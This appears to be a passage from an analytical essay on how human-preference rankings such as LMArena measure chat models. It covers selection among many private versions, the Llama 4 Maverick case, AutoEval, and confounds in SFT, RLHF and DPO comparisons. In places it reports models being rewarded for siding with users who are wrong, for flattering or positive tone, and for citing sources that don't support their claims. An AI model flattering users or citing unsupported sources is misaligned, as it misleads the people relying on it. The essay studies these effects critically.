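Agreeing with a user who is right isn't flattery, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model grade both how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In 12,759 Arena comparisons, the winning answer agreed with the user more than the losing answer did in 28.4% and less in 19.8%. The answer that agreed more won 59% of the comparisons in which the two differed. The figure was also 59% in Anthropic's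 data, but only 52% in Community Alignment, a collection of choices by people in five countries.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreeable answers is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. The Arena votes support the second claim less clearly. When users made valid factual claims, the share of comparisons that the more agreeable answer won was 14 percentage points higher than the share it lost. When users made invalid claims about morality or their relationships, the gap was 23 points, the largest for Arena in the paper's main breakdown. That group may contain little more than 100 comparisons, in which case the gap could be off by about 13 points either way. The result still suggests that Arena's voters may reward a model for taking their side in a quarrel when they are in the wrong.

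**Tone.** In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added tone and emoji to style control. A language model sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat negative ones 65% of the time. LMArena suggests this is due to requests such as "Roast me", where users want insults.

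These win rates overstate the effect of tone if cheerful answers also tend to be longer or come from stronger models. When LMArena estimated all the features together, length had a coefficient of 0.238, while the largest tone coefficient in size was −0.043, for negative answers. The coefficient for emoji was close to zero. Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, known for their expressive style, fell in the adjusted ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose.

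**Citations.** Search Arena, a 2025 study of chat models that search the web, found that people tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages didn't support the claims. Arena ranks models with web search separately, so those votes don't affect its text ranking. But a model without web search can still mention a law or a scientific study, for example in an email to a landlord, and Arena's style control doesn't count such references or check whether they exist.

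## How developers and platforms can distort a ranking

A developer can raise its place in a ranking without improving any model, by testing several versions and publishing only the best score. The platform affects the ranking too, because it decides how often to show each model, when to retire it and who receives the voting data.

### Picking the best of many

Suppose a developer enters 27 versions of a model that voters like equally well, and the platform measures each version's score with a standard error of 5 points. By chance, some versions will score too high and others too low. The highest of the 27 scores will be, on average, 2.0 standard errors above the true value, or about 10 points too high. In a crowded ranking, that can move a model up several places.

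Fresh votes on the released version are a new sample, so the earlier luck doesn't repeat. If the platform counts only the fresh votes, this excess disappears at once. If it adds them to the old votes, the excess shrinks as the old votes become a smaller share of the total.

| Equally good versions tested | Expected excess of the best score | After as many fresh votes again | After nine times as many fresh votes |
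|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 points | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 7.7 points | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| 27 | 10.0 points | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 11.2 points | 5.6 | 1.1 |

In practice the versions usually differ. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the measurement error is still 5, the highest-scoring of 27 versions will appear about 22 points better than the average version. About 18 of those points are real and the rest are luck. Fresh votes remove only the luck, because the platform's voters do prefer that version. It is less certain that anyone else would, since the developer chose it for its appeal to those voters.

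The ranking becomes unfair when some developers test 27 versions and others test one. If every developer tested 27, all their scores would be too high by a similar amount and the order would hardly change.

### Private tests on Arena

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues argue that this happened on Arena. They combined records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, they also collected 5,800 battles in early 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 unreleased models to Meta, 10 to Google, 7 to Amazon and none to academic labs. These counts are approximate because models can be wrong about who made them, but Arena didn't dispute the counts in its reply.

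Attentive users can often spot models that developers are testing before release. The Wikipedia article *Arena (AI platform)* lists OpenAI's GPT-5, which appeared under the codename "summit", and a Google image model that appeared as "Nano Banana". Users can't see how many other versions a developer tested and dropped.

Singh and colleagues call this an unstated policy that favored a few companies. Arena replied that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as the system had room for. But it also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers may test several versions, so the earlier wording may not have made this clear to everyone. Arena added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. This is a weak rebuttal because Cohere entered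 private versions as part of the study and, according to the paper, had never done so before.

The two sides also disagree about how much a developer can gain. *The Leaderboard Illusion* summarizes a simulation as showing a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, but its main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. The two figures can't both be right for the same simulation, because testing more versions can't lower the expected maximum. Arena correctly objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores, and that this choice determined the size of the gain.

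Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which fades as new votes arrive. This agrees with the last row of the table, and a standard error of 5 points is about right for 3,000 votes. But the estimate covers only gains from luck, while the simulation also includes real differences between versions. Arena argues that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. This argument is reasonable if "best" means best liked by Arena's voters.

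Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real platform. They entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B in Arena's ranking for models that read images. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the scores agree within their margins of error, which is true, since the 17-point difference is well inside its margin of about 30. But a developer that can discard the lower score still gains those places without improving its model. Collecting more votes on each copy would have narrowed the gap.

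Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap is slightly larger than its margin of error of about 34 points, so voters probably preferred the higher-scoring version. According to the paper, both were serious candidates for release, and each did slightly better on some benchmarks. A developer in that position could use the Arena scores to choose between them.

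### Exposure, data and retired models

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also compares how often Arena showed each company's models. On each company's busiest day, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in about 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for Reka, a small startup. These are peak figures, so they probably overstate the usual difference. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. Appearing more often doesn't raise a model's score, but it makes the score more precise and gives the developer more prompts.

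Singh and colleagues estimate that, over the whole period, OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%. Eighty-three open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models because it left out open-weight ones such as Llama, and put the correct share at 40.9%. The paper's two open categories add up to 38.6%, so the two sides now nearly agree on the open models' share but still disagree about whether the distribution is fair.

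Developers that serve their own models see every prompt Arena sends them. Those whose models run on another company's servers could request only 20% of the data on their models, according to the paper. LMArena's earlier rules, the *Chatbot Arena Policy*, offered developers of unreleased models samples of up to 20% of the votes. Entering more versions of a model also brings in more data. Cohere collected 5.9% of prompts with one version in the arena and 19.4% with three. That data can help in training because some prompts recur: 7.3% of those from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

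By April 2025, Arena had nearly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models but listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included 80% of the proprietary models, 88% of the open-weight ones and 89% of the open-source ones. These shares would have been almost equal if the 205 had included about ten more proprietary models, so the lack of notice seems a bigger problem than the imbalance. Arena agreed to mark retired models clearly and now keeps a public list of them.

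Retiring a model can change the scores of the models that remain. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two types of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first type but only 20% on the second, and the mix gradually shifted toward the second. With all four models present throughout, A ranked first. When they retired D halfway through, B ranked first because it kept its early wins over D and avoided the later losses.

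Arena's rules state that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however Arena chooses the pairs, but reweighting can't supply votes on prompts that arrived after a model left. The simulated models' results reversed far more sharply than those of most real models would, so the effect on Arena should be smaller.

### What the 112% gain measures

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a gain of up to 112% from training on Arena data. Singh and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere base model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples. The rest came from Cohere's own mix of instruction-following, multilingual, math and coding data. They trained each version for the same number of steps.

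They then tested the versions on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena. GPT-4o judged each answer against one from Llama 3.1 8B.

| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The 112% is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9%, a rise of 26.4 percentage points. Arena replied that the experiment used a static test and a machine judge instead of human votes, so it can't support a claim about scores on Arena. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings correlate 98.6% with Arena's. But that correlation was measured on models that hadn't been trained for this comparison, and may be weaker for models trained on similar data.

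The experiment also doesn't show why the win rate rose. SFT examples contain answers as well as prompts, so the model may have learned from better answers instead of from familiar questions. It may also have improved because it saw more ordinary chat. MMLU can't separate these explanations, since its multiple-choice questions mostly test knowledge. A better control would replace the Arena data with equally good conversations from another source and have people judge the results. The gain is large enough to make some benefit on Arena likely, but the size of that benefit is unknown.

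Several of the researchers, including the first author and the three corresponding authors, worked at Cohere's research lab, and Arena ranks Cohere's models. The paper discloses this and explains that the study began when Cohere's Aya Expanse seemed to appear in too few battles. Arena was defending its own reputation and its relationships with the large developers. Readers can check both sides' arithmetic, but only Arena has the full record of private tests.

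### The Llama 4 Maverick that people couldn't download

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick as an open-weight model. Arena's ranking listed a different version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. Press reports at the time said the experimental version ranked second and the released version ranked 32nd once Arena had tested it.

In a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also said Meta's reading of the rules didn't match what Arena expected from developers. Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles so that people could see which answers had won.

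The voters had judged the experimental version fairly, and more votes would only have made that version's score more precise. The score misled people because it appeared to belong to a model they could download. The case also shows how far a developer can raise a model's rank by tuning it for votes, although the two versions may have differed in other ways too.

Arena promised to update its rules. Under Arena's policy as of late October 2026, a model can enter the ranking only if the public can download it, reach it through an API or use it in a service such as ChatGPT. Arena makes an exception for a model that is about to come out, if the developer:

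- publicly commits to releasing it within two weeks;
- confirms in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release;
- keeps it available for at least 30 days.

If the released model differs from the one tested, Arena removes it from the ranking until it can test the released model. The April 2026 version of Arena's rules had similar conditions, but the newer version also requires public access to be global. These rules would have kept the experimental Maverick out, or at least given Arena clear grounds to remove it.

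The rules do much less to limit selection among versions. Developers may still test several unreleased versions under anonymous labels, receive the results privately and withdraw a version before its score has settled. Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score and to limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time, but Arena has done neither.

In September 2025, Arena began marking a model's score as "preliminary" if people had tested the model anonymously before release. It removes the mark once the model has received enough new votes. In its earlier reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena had proposed a threshold of 2,000 new votes, but only for developers that tested more than ten versions in parallel. The current rule applies however many versions a developer tests, but it doesn't specify how many votes are enough.

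The policy also doesn't require Arena to discard the old votes, so part of the excess could remain when the mark comes off. Arena has sometimes dropped early votes. On 12 July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores in four rankings, including code and search, using only votes from 1 July onward. Arena gave no reason in the changelog.

### Organized false votes

People outside the platform can distort a ranking by voting for a chosen model regardless of its answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* cites 2025 work that found this feasible, by Min and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues (a different team from the one that tested deletions). Singh and colleagues didn't look for such voting on Arena because they lacked the raw voting records.

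Hidden model names and the filter for abnormal voting patterns offer some protection. Arena also discards conversations in which a visitor tries to make a model reveal its identity (less than 4% of votes in July 2025). It limits how many votes count for very common prompts, which removes about another 10%.

None of these filters can reliably catch organized voters who behave like ordinary visitors, and the tests of deleted and reversed votes showed that a small lead is easy to overturn. Arena has a good reason not to publish its detection rules in detail, because that would help people evade them. But without those details, outsiders can't judge how well the rules work.

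### Selling evaluations to the companies it ranks

In September 2025, LMArena began selling evaluations to developers and other businesses. It said the service would use its community's votes to identify a model's strengths and weaknesses, and would include samples of the feedback and guaranteed delivery times. It promised to evaluate every model by the same method, regardless of commercial interest, and to keep the public ranking free.

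The service grew quickly. In a January press release, LMArena (2026) put its annualized revenue above $30 million and named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies using its evaluations to improve their models, including for "user preferences". By June the figure had reached $100 million, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026). The company raised more funding later in the year, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

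Arena ranks companies by how well their models please its voters and also sells them information about how to please those voters. The investment research firm Sacra reports that customers pay by the number of battles, votes and prompts they use. Arena earns more when developers test more, so strictly limiting the number of private model versions they can test could reduce its revenue.

There is no evidence that paying customers get higher scores for the same votes, and Arena publishes its ranking code, which makes it harder to change the scoring secretly. But Singh and colleagues found that Arena's public data leaves out battles involving private models, so outsiders can't count how many versions a customer tested before releasing one. They would need that number to estimate how much the released model's score is inflated.

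### Scores within an hour

Testing many versions with live voters is slow. At 3,000 votes each, 27 versions need 81,000 votes. Arena introduced AutoEval on 30 July 2026, according to its list of posts. The tool predicts a new model's score from past votes, so it could remove the need for many of these live votes.

Arena trained a reward model on millions of votes to evaluate new models. The software takes prompts and answers from recent battles and has the new model write a competing answer to each prompt. The reward model scores both answers, and the software converts the difference into a fraction of a vote. If the new model's answer scores 0.4 higher, it gets about 60% of the vote. The software adds these votes to the human votes on other models and calculates Arena scores in the usual way.

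The process takes less than an hour. Arena labels the result "AutoEval" and updates it when enough people have voted.

To test the method, Arena trained a reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and predicted the scores of models released later. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation above 0.98. In comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the one voters preferred over 90% of the time when the models' true scores differed by more than 10 points, and every time when they differed by more than 15. This is strong evidence that past votes can predict how much voters will like an ordinary new model.

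It is weaker evidence about versions of a single model, which may be only a few points apart. Most of the test models also came out before AutoEval was available, so their developers probably hadn't selected them for high AutoEval scores. The predictions could become less accurate once developers start doing so.

Arena suggests using AutoEval to shortlist promising models from a large pool. If developers can do this freely, they could score hundreds of versions, train the best one further and score it again before anyone votes. If a developer screened 1,000 equally good versions and the prediction errors had a standard deviation of 5 points, the top version's predicted score would be about 16 points too high.

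Human votes after release would correct most of this error, but they would arrive after the launch announcement and the first news reports. A developer could therefore benefit from a temporarily high AutoEval score. Arena could discourage this by limiting how many versions each developer can score and by publishing the difference between predicted and final scores. If the predicted scores for one company's models were repeatedly too high, the company would probably be selecting versions that benefited from the reward model's mistakes.

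If AutoEval's reward model has learned from Arena's voters to favor long or flattering answers, a developer that uses AutoEval to select versions will tend to get more such answers. Human votes would not correct this bias, because live voters have the same preference and will confirm the high score.

AutoEval makes tuning for votes much easier, especially for companies that never had enough data to build a good predictor. The incentive to tune for votes already existed, since developers could train their own reward models on the votes Arena releases. AutoEval could also reduce the advantage of large developers if small ones get the same access.

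## Why a preference win may not show that a training method is better

Even if raters' preference for model X over model Y isn't due to chance, false votes or a lucky pick among many versions, it doesn't by itself show that X's alignment method is better than Y's. Raters compare finished models, which differ in more than their alignment methods.

For example, X's method might add 20 fewer points than Y's to a model's Arena score, while X's *base model* (the pretrained model a developer starts from) adds 80 more. X then leads by 60 points and wins about 59% of decisive votes. A developer who adopted X's method because of this win would end up with a worse model than Y's method would have produced.

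### What has to be equal

A win is good evidence about a method only if the two models match in the other things that affect votes:

- the base model;
- the data, meaning the prompts, answers and human judgments used in training;
- compute, the total amount of calculation spent on training;
- tuning effort, the number of settings the developer tried before choosing a final model;
- answer length;
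- the distance between the test prompts and each model's training data.

Equal data is hard to define when two methods learn from different kinds of examples. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) compares several methods on one base model. SFT gets 10,000 preferred answers and DPO gets 10,000 pairs, so DPO trains on twice as many answers. Researchers could instead equalize the number of answers, the number of human judgments or the cost of collecting them, and the winner might depend on which they chose.

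Methods trained with identical settings may still not be equally well tuned. *Less Data, Better Alignment* uses the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for every method, but a rate that suits one method may be poor for another. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik (2026) trained models of several sizes with a dense grid of DPO settings and found that the results depended strongly on the learning rate and on β, which controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. Mahadik concludes that researchers must tune these settings for each model, dataset and test. If researchers tune a new method carefully but run DPO with default settings, the new method may win only because of the tuning.

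*Pre-DPO* (2025) describes a fairer procedure that tunes each method separately. The researchers tried seven values of β for DPO and twelve combinations of settings for SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't use the starting model as a reference. They then tried four learning rates with each method's two best settings. That makes about 15 trial runs for DPO and 20 for SimPO, a difference that should hardly matter.

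Public rankings of finished products control for almost none of the factors besides training method that could explain a win. Companies usually start from their own base models, train on private data and combine several alignment methods. They rarely publish how much compute they used or how many versions they tried. Arena's style control adjusts for answer length, but it can't adjust for a stronger base model or for training on prompts that resemble Arena's.

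### InstructGPT and the missing control

OpenAI's InstructGPT study came much closer to a controlled comparison, because the SFT and RLHF models both started from GPT-3. The SFT model learned from example answers to about 13,000 prompts. The RLHF model started as an SFT model, and its training also used rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

Ouyang and colleagues report that the largest RLHF model won 73.4% of comparisons with the largest SFT model, with a margin of error of two points. This is strong evidence that adding RLHF after SFT produced answers the raters preferred. It doesn't show that ranking answers was a better use of the contractors' time than writing more examples, because the RLHF model had the benefit of both SFT and the rankings. Comparing it with a third model, trained on additional examples that cost as much as the rankings,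 would have tested that.

The RLHF model also took about 12 times as much compute to train, 60 petaflop/s-days compared with 4.9. (One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations per second for a day.) More compute alone probably wouldn't have closed the gap, because the SFT model had already gone through its examples 16 times. OpenAI had also chosen the baseline carefully, using the version of the SFT model that its reward model scored highest.

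In the same project, OpenAI also used supervised training to fine-tune GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks, with about a million examples from each. The FLAN model won 29.8% of comparisons against the ordinary SFT model, and the T0 model won 26.8%. All three models had the same base and type of training, yet changing the data moved the win rate about as far from 50% as adding RLHF did.

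In direct comparisons, InstructGPT beat the FLAN model 78% of the time and the T0 model 79%. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the public collections used to train FLAN and T0, which favor tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. A reader who knew only that InstructGPT used RLHF and the other two didn't might credit RLHF with the whole difference, but the ordinary SFT model, which was trained without RLHF, also beat both easily.

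### Eleven volunteers and the case for DPO

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, compares it directly with RLHF. The researchers used each method to train a model to summarize Reddit posts. Both models started from the same SFT model, GPT-J, and used the human preferences OpenAI had collected for its earlier summary project. Volunteers then chose which of two summaries better captured a post's important points. The researchers ran this human study to check whether GPT-4 could stand in for people, so they also had GPT-4 judge the summaries, using two versions of its instructions.

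Each row of the table shows how often a model beat the RLHF model at temperature 0.

| Model | Human votes | Human win rate | GPT-4, simple instructions | GPT-4, asked to value concision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 272 | 58% | 47% | 54% |
| SFT, temperature 0.25 | 122 | 43% | 27% | 32% |
| The same RLHF model, temperature 1.0 | 199 | 17% | 13% | 12% |

If the 272 votes on DPO were independent, its true win rate would probably lie between 52% and 64%. But each volunteer made 25 judgments, and the totals suggest that each person worked on only one row of the table, which would mean that 11 people produced the DPO result. A correlation of 0.05 between one person's votes would widen the margin of error to nearly nine points, and the result would no longer rule out an even split.

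The last row shows that changing the temperature had a much larger effect than switching from RLHF to DPO. The RLHF model at temperature 1 lost 83% of comparisons with the same model at temperature 0. If Rafailov and colleagues had compared DPO at a good temperature with RLHF at a bad one, DPO would have looked far better than it was. They avoided this by running the RLHF model at its best temperature.

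The DPO researchers did little to tune β for DPO, so extra tuning probably doesn't explain its win. Their dialogue experiment was less balanced. They tried an RLHF model from another source, but no prompt or temperature they tested made it better than an ordinary base model. As a rough substitute, they generated 128 answers and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. One bad implementation is weak evidence of what RLHF can do. GPT-4 was also the only judge of the dialogue answers.

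GPT-4 slightly favored RLHF with the simple instructions and slightly favored DPO when the researchers also told it that summaries should be concise. With this many votes, neither result is clearly different from 50%. The researchers used the second set of instructions for their main results because they found that GPT-4 favored longer, more repetitive summaries than people did.

They also tested both models on news articles, which neither had trained on. At temperature 0, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones in 36% of cases, and RLHF's in 26%. This suggests that DPO's advantage wasn't limited to Reddit posts, although no people judged the news summaries.

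The study is reasonable evidence that DPO could match RLHF on summaries while being simpler to run, but weak evidence that people generally prefer chat models trained with DPO.

### LIMA against larger products

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how well a model could perform with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and no training on preferences. They made the model, also called LIMA, by training Meta's LLaMA 65B on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Crowd workers compared its answers with other models' answers on 300 prompts, and judged LIMA's at least as good in 65% of comparisons with OpenAI's DaVinci003, 58% with Google's Bard, 46% with Anthropic's Claude and 43% with GPT-4.

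These percentages include ties. Bard's answer was better in 42% of comparisons. Zhou and colleagues describe this result as the opposite of the one against DaVinci003, so Bard apparently won more often than it lost.

Zhou and colleagues call LIMA's lead over DaVinci003 striking because OpenAI had trained DaVinci003 with RLHF, "a supposedly superior alignment method". But the two models also had different base models, which matters especially if the paper's "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis" is right. It holds that models learn almost everything they know in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches them which style and format to use. LIMA may then have won largely because LLaMA was a better base model. In that case, the comparison supports the view that pretraining matters but doesn't show whether SFT or RLHF is the better method.

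The test prompts may also have favored LIMA. The researchers wrote 230 of them and took the other 70 from Reddit. Separate groups of researchers wrote the training and test prompts, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge "significant contact between the groups" beforehand. The commercial models' developers may have trained them on millions of real users' prompts, which would have given those models an advantage too. It is hard to tell which effect was larger.

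Only one opponent in the human study, Alpaca 65B, shared LIMA's base model. The researchers made it by training LLaMA 65B on 52,000 examples, and raters tended to prefer LIMA. Both models were trained with SFT, so the comparison tests the training data rather than the method. The result suggests that a small set of good examples can produce a better model than a much larger set of weaker ones.

Even here, length could have contributed to LIMA's win over Alpaca. LIMA's training answers from Stack Exchange averaged over 500 tokens, and those from wikiHow averaged 1,811. A model that learned to write at similar length would have had an advantage with many raters, and the test's limit of 2,048 tokens per answer wouldn't have removed that advantage. The researchers also chose LIMA's final version by hand, using 50 prompts from the group that wrote its training prompts. If Alpaca's version wasn't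 chosen the same way, some of the gap could be due to this selection.

### Grading preference training with preferences

RLHF and DPO train a model on the same kind of judgment that a preference test collects, so the test measures what they optimize more directly than what SFT optimizes. That is fine if the question is which method makes a model more popular, but the reasoning becomes circular when people use the win as independent evidence that preference training produces better answers in some other sense.

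Training and testing overlap most when the same people supply the training data and judge the result. The model may then have learned their personal habits. OpenAI's second group of raters had supplied no training data, and they also preferred InstructGPT, so the model hadn't simply learned the quirks of about 40 people. But the test couldn't rule out that it had learned tastes both groups shared.

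A win rate can also be computed without human judges. *Users as Annotators* (2025) defines the win rate of a model trained with DPO as the share of prompts on which a reward model scores the trained model's answer higher than the base model's. A high win rate then shows that the trained model's answers usually score higher, but people might not prefer them.

Training and evaluation can also use the same format of judgment. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected judgments in two formats on the same answers from Alpaca-7B. In one, the judge rated each answer from one to seven. In the other, the judge chose between two answers or called them equal. When the researchers converted the ratings into choices by picking the higher-rated answer, the two formats gave different verdicts in about 59% of 500 human comparisons.

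That figure overstates how much the formats contradicted each other. In 45% of the comparisons, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats produced opposite winners in only 14.2% of the comparisons, though that is still about a third of the cases in which both produced a winner.

Much of the difference between the ratings and the pairwise choices could be ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues measured how often raters agreed with one another about pairs of answers, giving half credit if only one verdict was a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Under the same rule, the ratings and the pairwise choices agree 63.1% of the time, so in the human data, changing the format seems to matter about as much as changing the rater. But GPT-3.5, which judged the answers in both formats, also gave different verdicts 58% of the time, and those can't come from differences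 between people.

The researchers then tested whether the format used for evaluation favors the model trained on it. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its pairwise choices. Alpaca wrote 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model picked the best answer to each instruction. People compared the chosen answers with DaVinci003's, using both ratings and pairwise choices. With pairwise choices, an ordinary Alpaca answer beat DaVinci003's 33.9% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate.

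| Reward model trained on | Gain when people chose between answers | Gain when people rated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choices | 11.2 | 4.3 |
| Ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |

When responses are evaluated by pairwise comparison, training on pairwise choices looks about twice as effective as training on ratings. When responses are evaluated by ratings, the two methods are level, since the 0.7-point difference is far too small to matter. If each of the 553 instructions got one human verdict, the 5.9-point gap in the first column could have a standard error of up to three points, so the human evidence alone isn't conclusive. But the same pattern appeared when GPT-3.5 was the judge, and again when the researchers changed the reward model or how they used it.

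The reward models were trained only on GPT-3.5's judgments, so the human evaluators weren't favoring models trained to match their own earlier choices. More likely, people notice different things when they compare two answers than when they rate one. If so, pairwise voting sites such as Arena could give some advantage to methods trained on pairwise choices. Bansal and colleagues didn't compare RLHF or DPO with SFT to test this.

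### Newer experiments, with fewer people

Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) report one of the most careful recent human comparisons in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*. They wanted a model to answer questions in line with Islamic ethical, theological and legal traditions. Over about a year, seven experts helped create roughly 2,800 example answers and 5,400 preference pairs in Arabic and English. The researchers compared a baseline model with one that added SFT on the example answers and another that added training on both the examples and the preference pairs.

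Experts judged the models' answers to 150 new prompts without knowing which model wrote which answer. They preferred the SFT model to the baseline in 51.3% of judgments and the baseline in 14.4%. They preferred the third model to the SFT model in 28.0% of judgments and the SFT model in 20.9%. The first difference was highly significant, but the second was not (p = 0.166). Two equally good models would produce a gap at least as large as the second about one time in six.

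The third model won about 57% of the decisive judgments against the SFT model, almost the same as DPO's 58% against RLHF in the 2023 study. Sencar and colleagues tested for significance by prompt, so several judgments on one prompt didn't count as independent evidence. That is the right approach, but detecting a true win rate of 57% takes about 385 independent decisive judgments, more than 150 prompts can provide. The preference data may well have helped.

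The experiment also can't show that SFT is better than preference training. The third model got more data as well as more training and, like InstructGPT, it started with the benefits of SFT. The experts were well suited to judge whether the models followed this ethical framework, but a method that works for this purpose may not be the best for a general assistant.

Most researchers now use language models as judges to compare alignment methods. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) gives the usual reason, that such judges offer a "scalable and consistent proxy" for human evaluation. *Less Data, Better Alignment* uses GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7, which is safer than relying on one company's model, although both could still be biased toward long answers. The consistency of these judges also depends on the test. *SGDPO* (2025) reports that GPT's verdicts on identical answers varied notably between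 repeated runs of AlpacaEval 2, a widely used automatic test, but much less on MT-Bench.

Some projects add a small human check. For *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), three non-experts compared 150 pairs of answers from a model before and after reinforcement learning. A check this size can detect a large improvement or a serious failure, but it can't reliably distinguish a 53% win rate from an even split.

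### One training run is not a method

A number called the *seed* determines random details of training, such as the order of the examples, so two runs with the same data and settings but different seeds produce slightly different models. If researchers train only one model with each method, voters may prefer one of them because of a lucky run rather than a better method.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a direct test of how much results vary between training runs. The researchers repeated one training recipe with new seeds and kept everything else the same. The variation in scores on a fixed benchmark was about twice as large as the sampling error people usually report. The researchers did not measure human votes, but those could vary between runs too.

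Results were more stable in other projects. In *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (2025), the researchers trained each main model only once, but three repeated SFT runs on one dataset gave win rates close to the original ones. In *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025), the same method of selecting a third of the training data was best across three seeds. How much the seed matters therefore seems to depend on the experiment, and researchers can't know without repeating some of their runs.

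Cost is the main obstacle to repeating the training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) explains that most of its results come from a single model because extra evaluation costs little compared with retraining. But extra evaluation only measures that one model more precisely.

### A sound experiment

Suppose researchers want to know whether people prefer models trained with DPO or with RLHF on the same human preference pairs. They apply SFT to one open base model and start every later run from the resulting model. RLHF takes its prompts only from the preference pairs. Both methods have the same limit on total compute, which includes trial runs and RLHF's reward model.

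Each method gets 16 trial runs. The researchers pick the best settings, including the temperature, on prompts they won't use in the final test. They can judge these trials with a language model that had no part in the training, but they shouldn't use the RLHF reward model, because it would favor the method trained to maximize its scores.

To match length, the researchers consider only settings whose average answer length is within 5% of the SFT model's. Individual answers will still differ in length, so the researchers also apply style control as a check. A smaller second test should not restrict length, because a method may deserve credit for learning when a longer answer is useful.

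The researchers then train eight final models with each method, using new seeds, and match them at random into eight pairs. They want an 80% chance of detecting an average win rate of 55%. Suppose the trial runs suggest that the true win rate has a standard deviation of three percentage points across pairs. One pair would not be enough, however many votes the researchers collected, because a method that wins 55% on average could easily produce a pair with a true win rate of 50% or 60%.

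With eight pairs, the sample size follows in four steps:

1. After allowing for the small number of runs, the standard error of the average win rate can be at most about 1.5 points.
2. Variation between runs contributes 3/√8, or about 1.1 points. The errors combine as squares, so the votes can also contribute about 1.1 points, which takes roughly 2,040 independent decisive votes.
3. If each rater casts ten votes, with a correlation of 0.1 between them, the number rises to about 3,900.
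4. Models trained from the same starting point will often tie. Bakshi and colleagues found ties in 44% of votes between versions of one model, and at that rate the researchers need about 7,000 votes in total.

A test of whether the training method is better would recruit 700 raters who supplied none of the training data. They should work from newly written instructions and see the answers in random order without the models' names. Following Bansal and colleagues, a separate panel could rate answers one at a time to check whether the winner depends on the pairwise format.

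Each vote uses a different prompt, so the researchers need 7,000 prompts. Half come from the same source as the training pairs and half from elsewhere. Each half contains equal numbers of simple and difficult requests. They publish the win rate for each of the four groups as well as the average. If DPO wins only on prompts from the training source, its advantage may not extend to other uses.

Before collecting any votes, the researchers publish the settings, the weight of each prompt group, how they will treat ties, and the total number of votes, 7,000. They don't stop early if one method is ahead. If they checked the result every few hundred votes and stopped as soon as it looked significant, they would declare a winner between two equally good methods far more often than the intended 5% of the time.

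## Where preference departs from correctness and safety

The experiment with 700 raters could show which training method people prefer, but not which one produces more accurate or safer answers. A vote records the rater's approval at the time of reading. In the earlier landlord email example, the tenant chose the longer version because it looked more likely to get the deposit back. They would have voted the same way if the cited law didn't exist, if the email falsely accused the landlord of theft, or if its deadline later turned a friendly negotiation into a lawsuit. Votes therefore may not reflect errors the rater can't detect, harm to other people, or later effects.

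### Errors that look right

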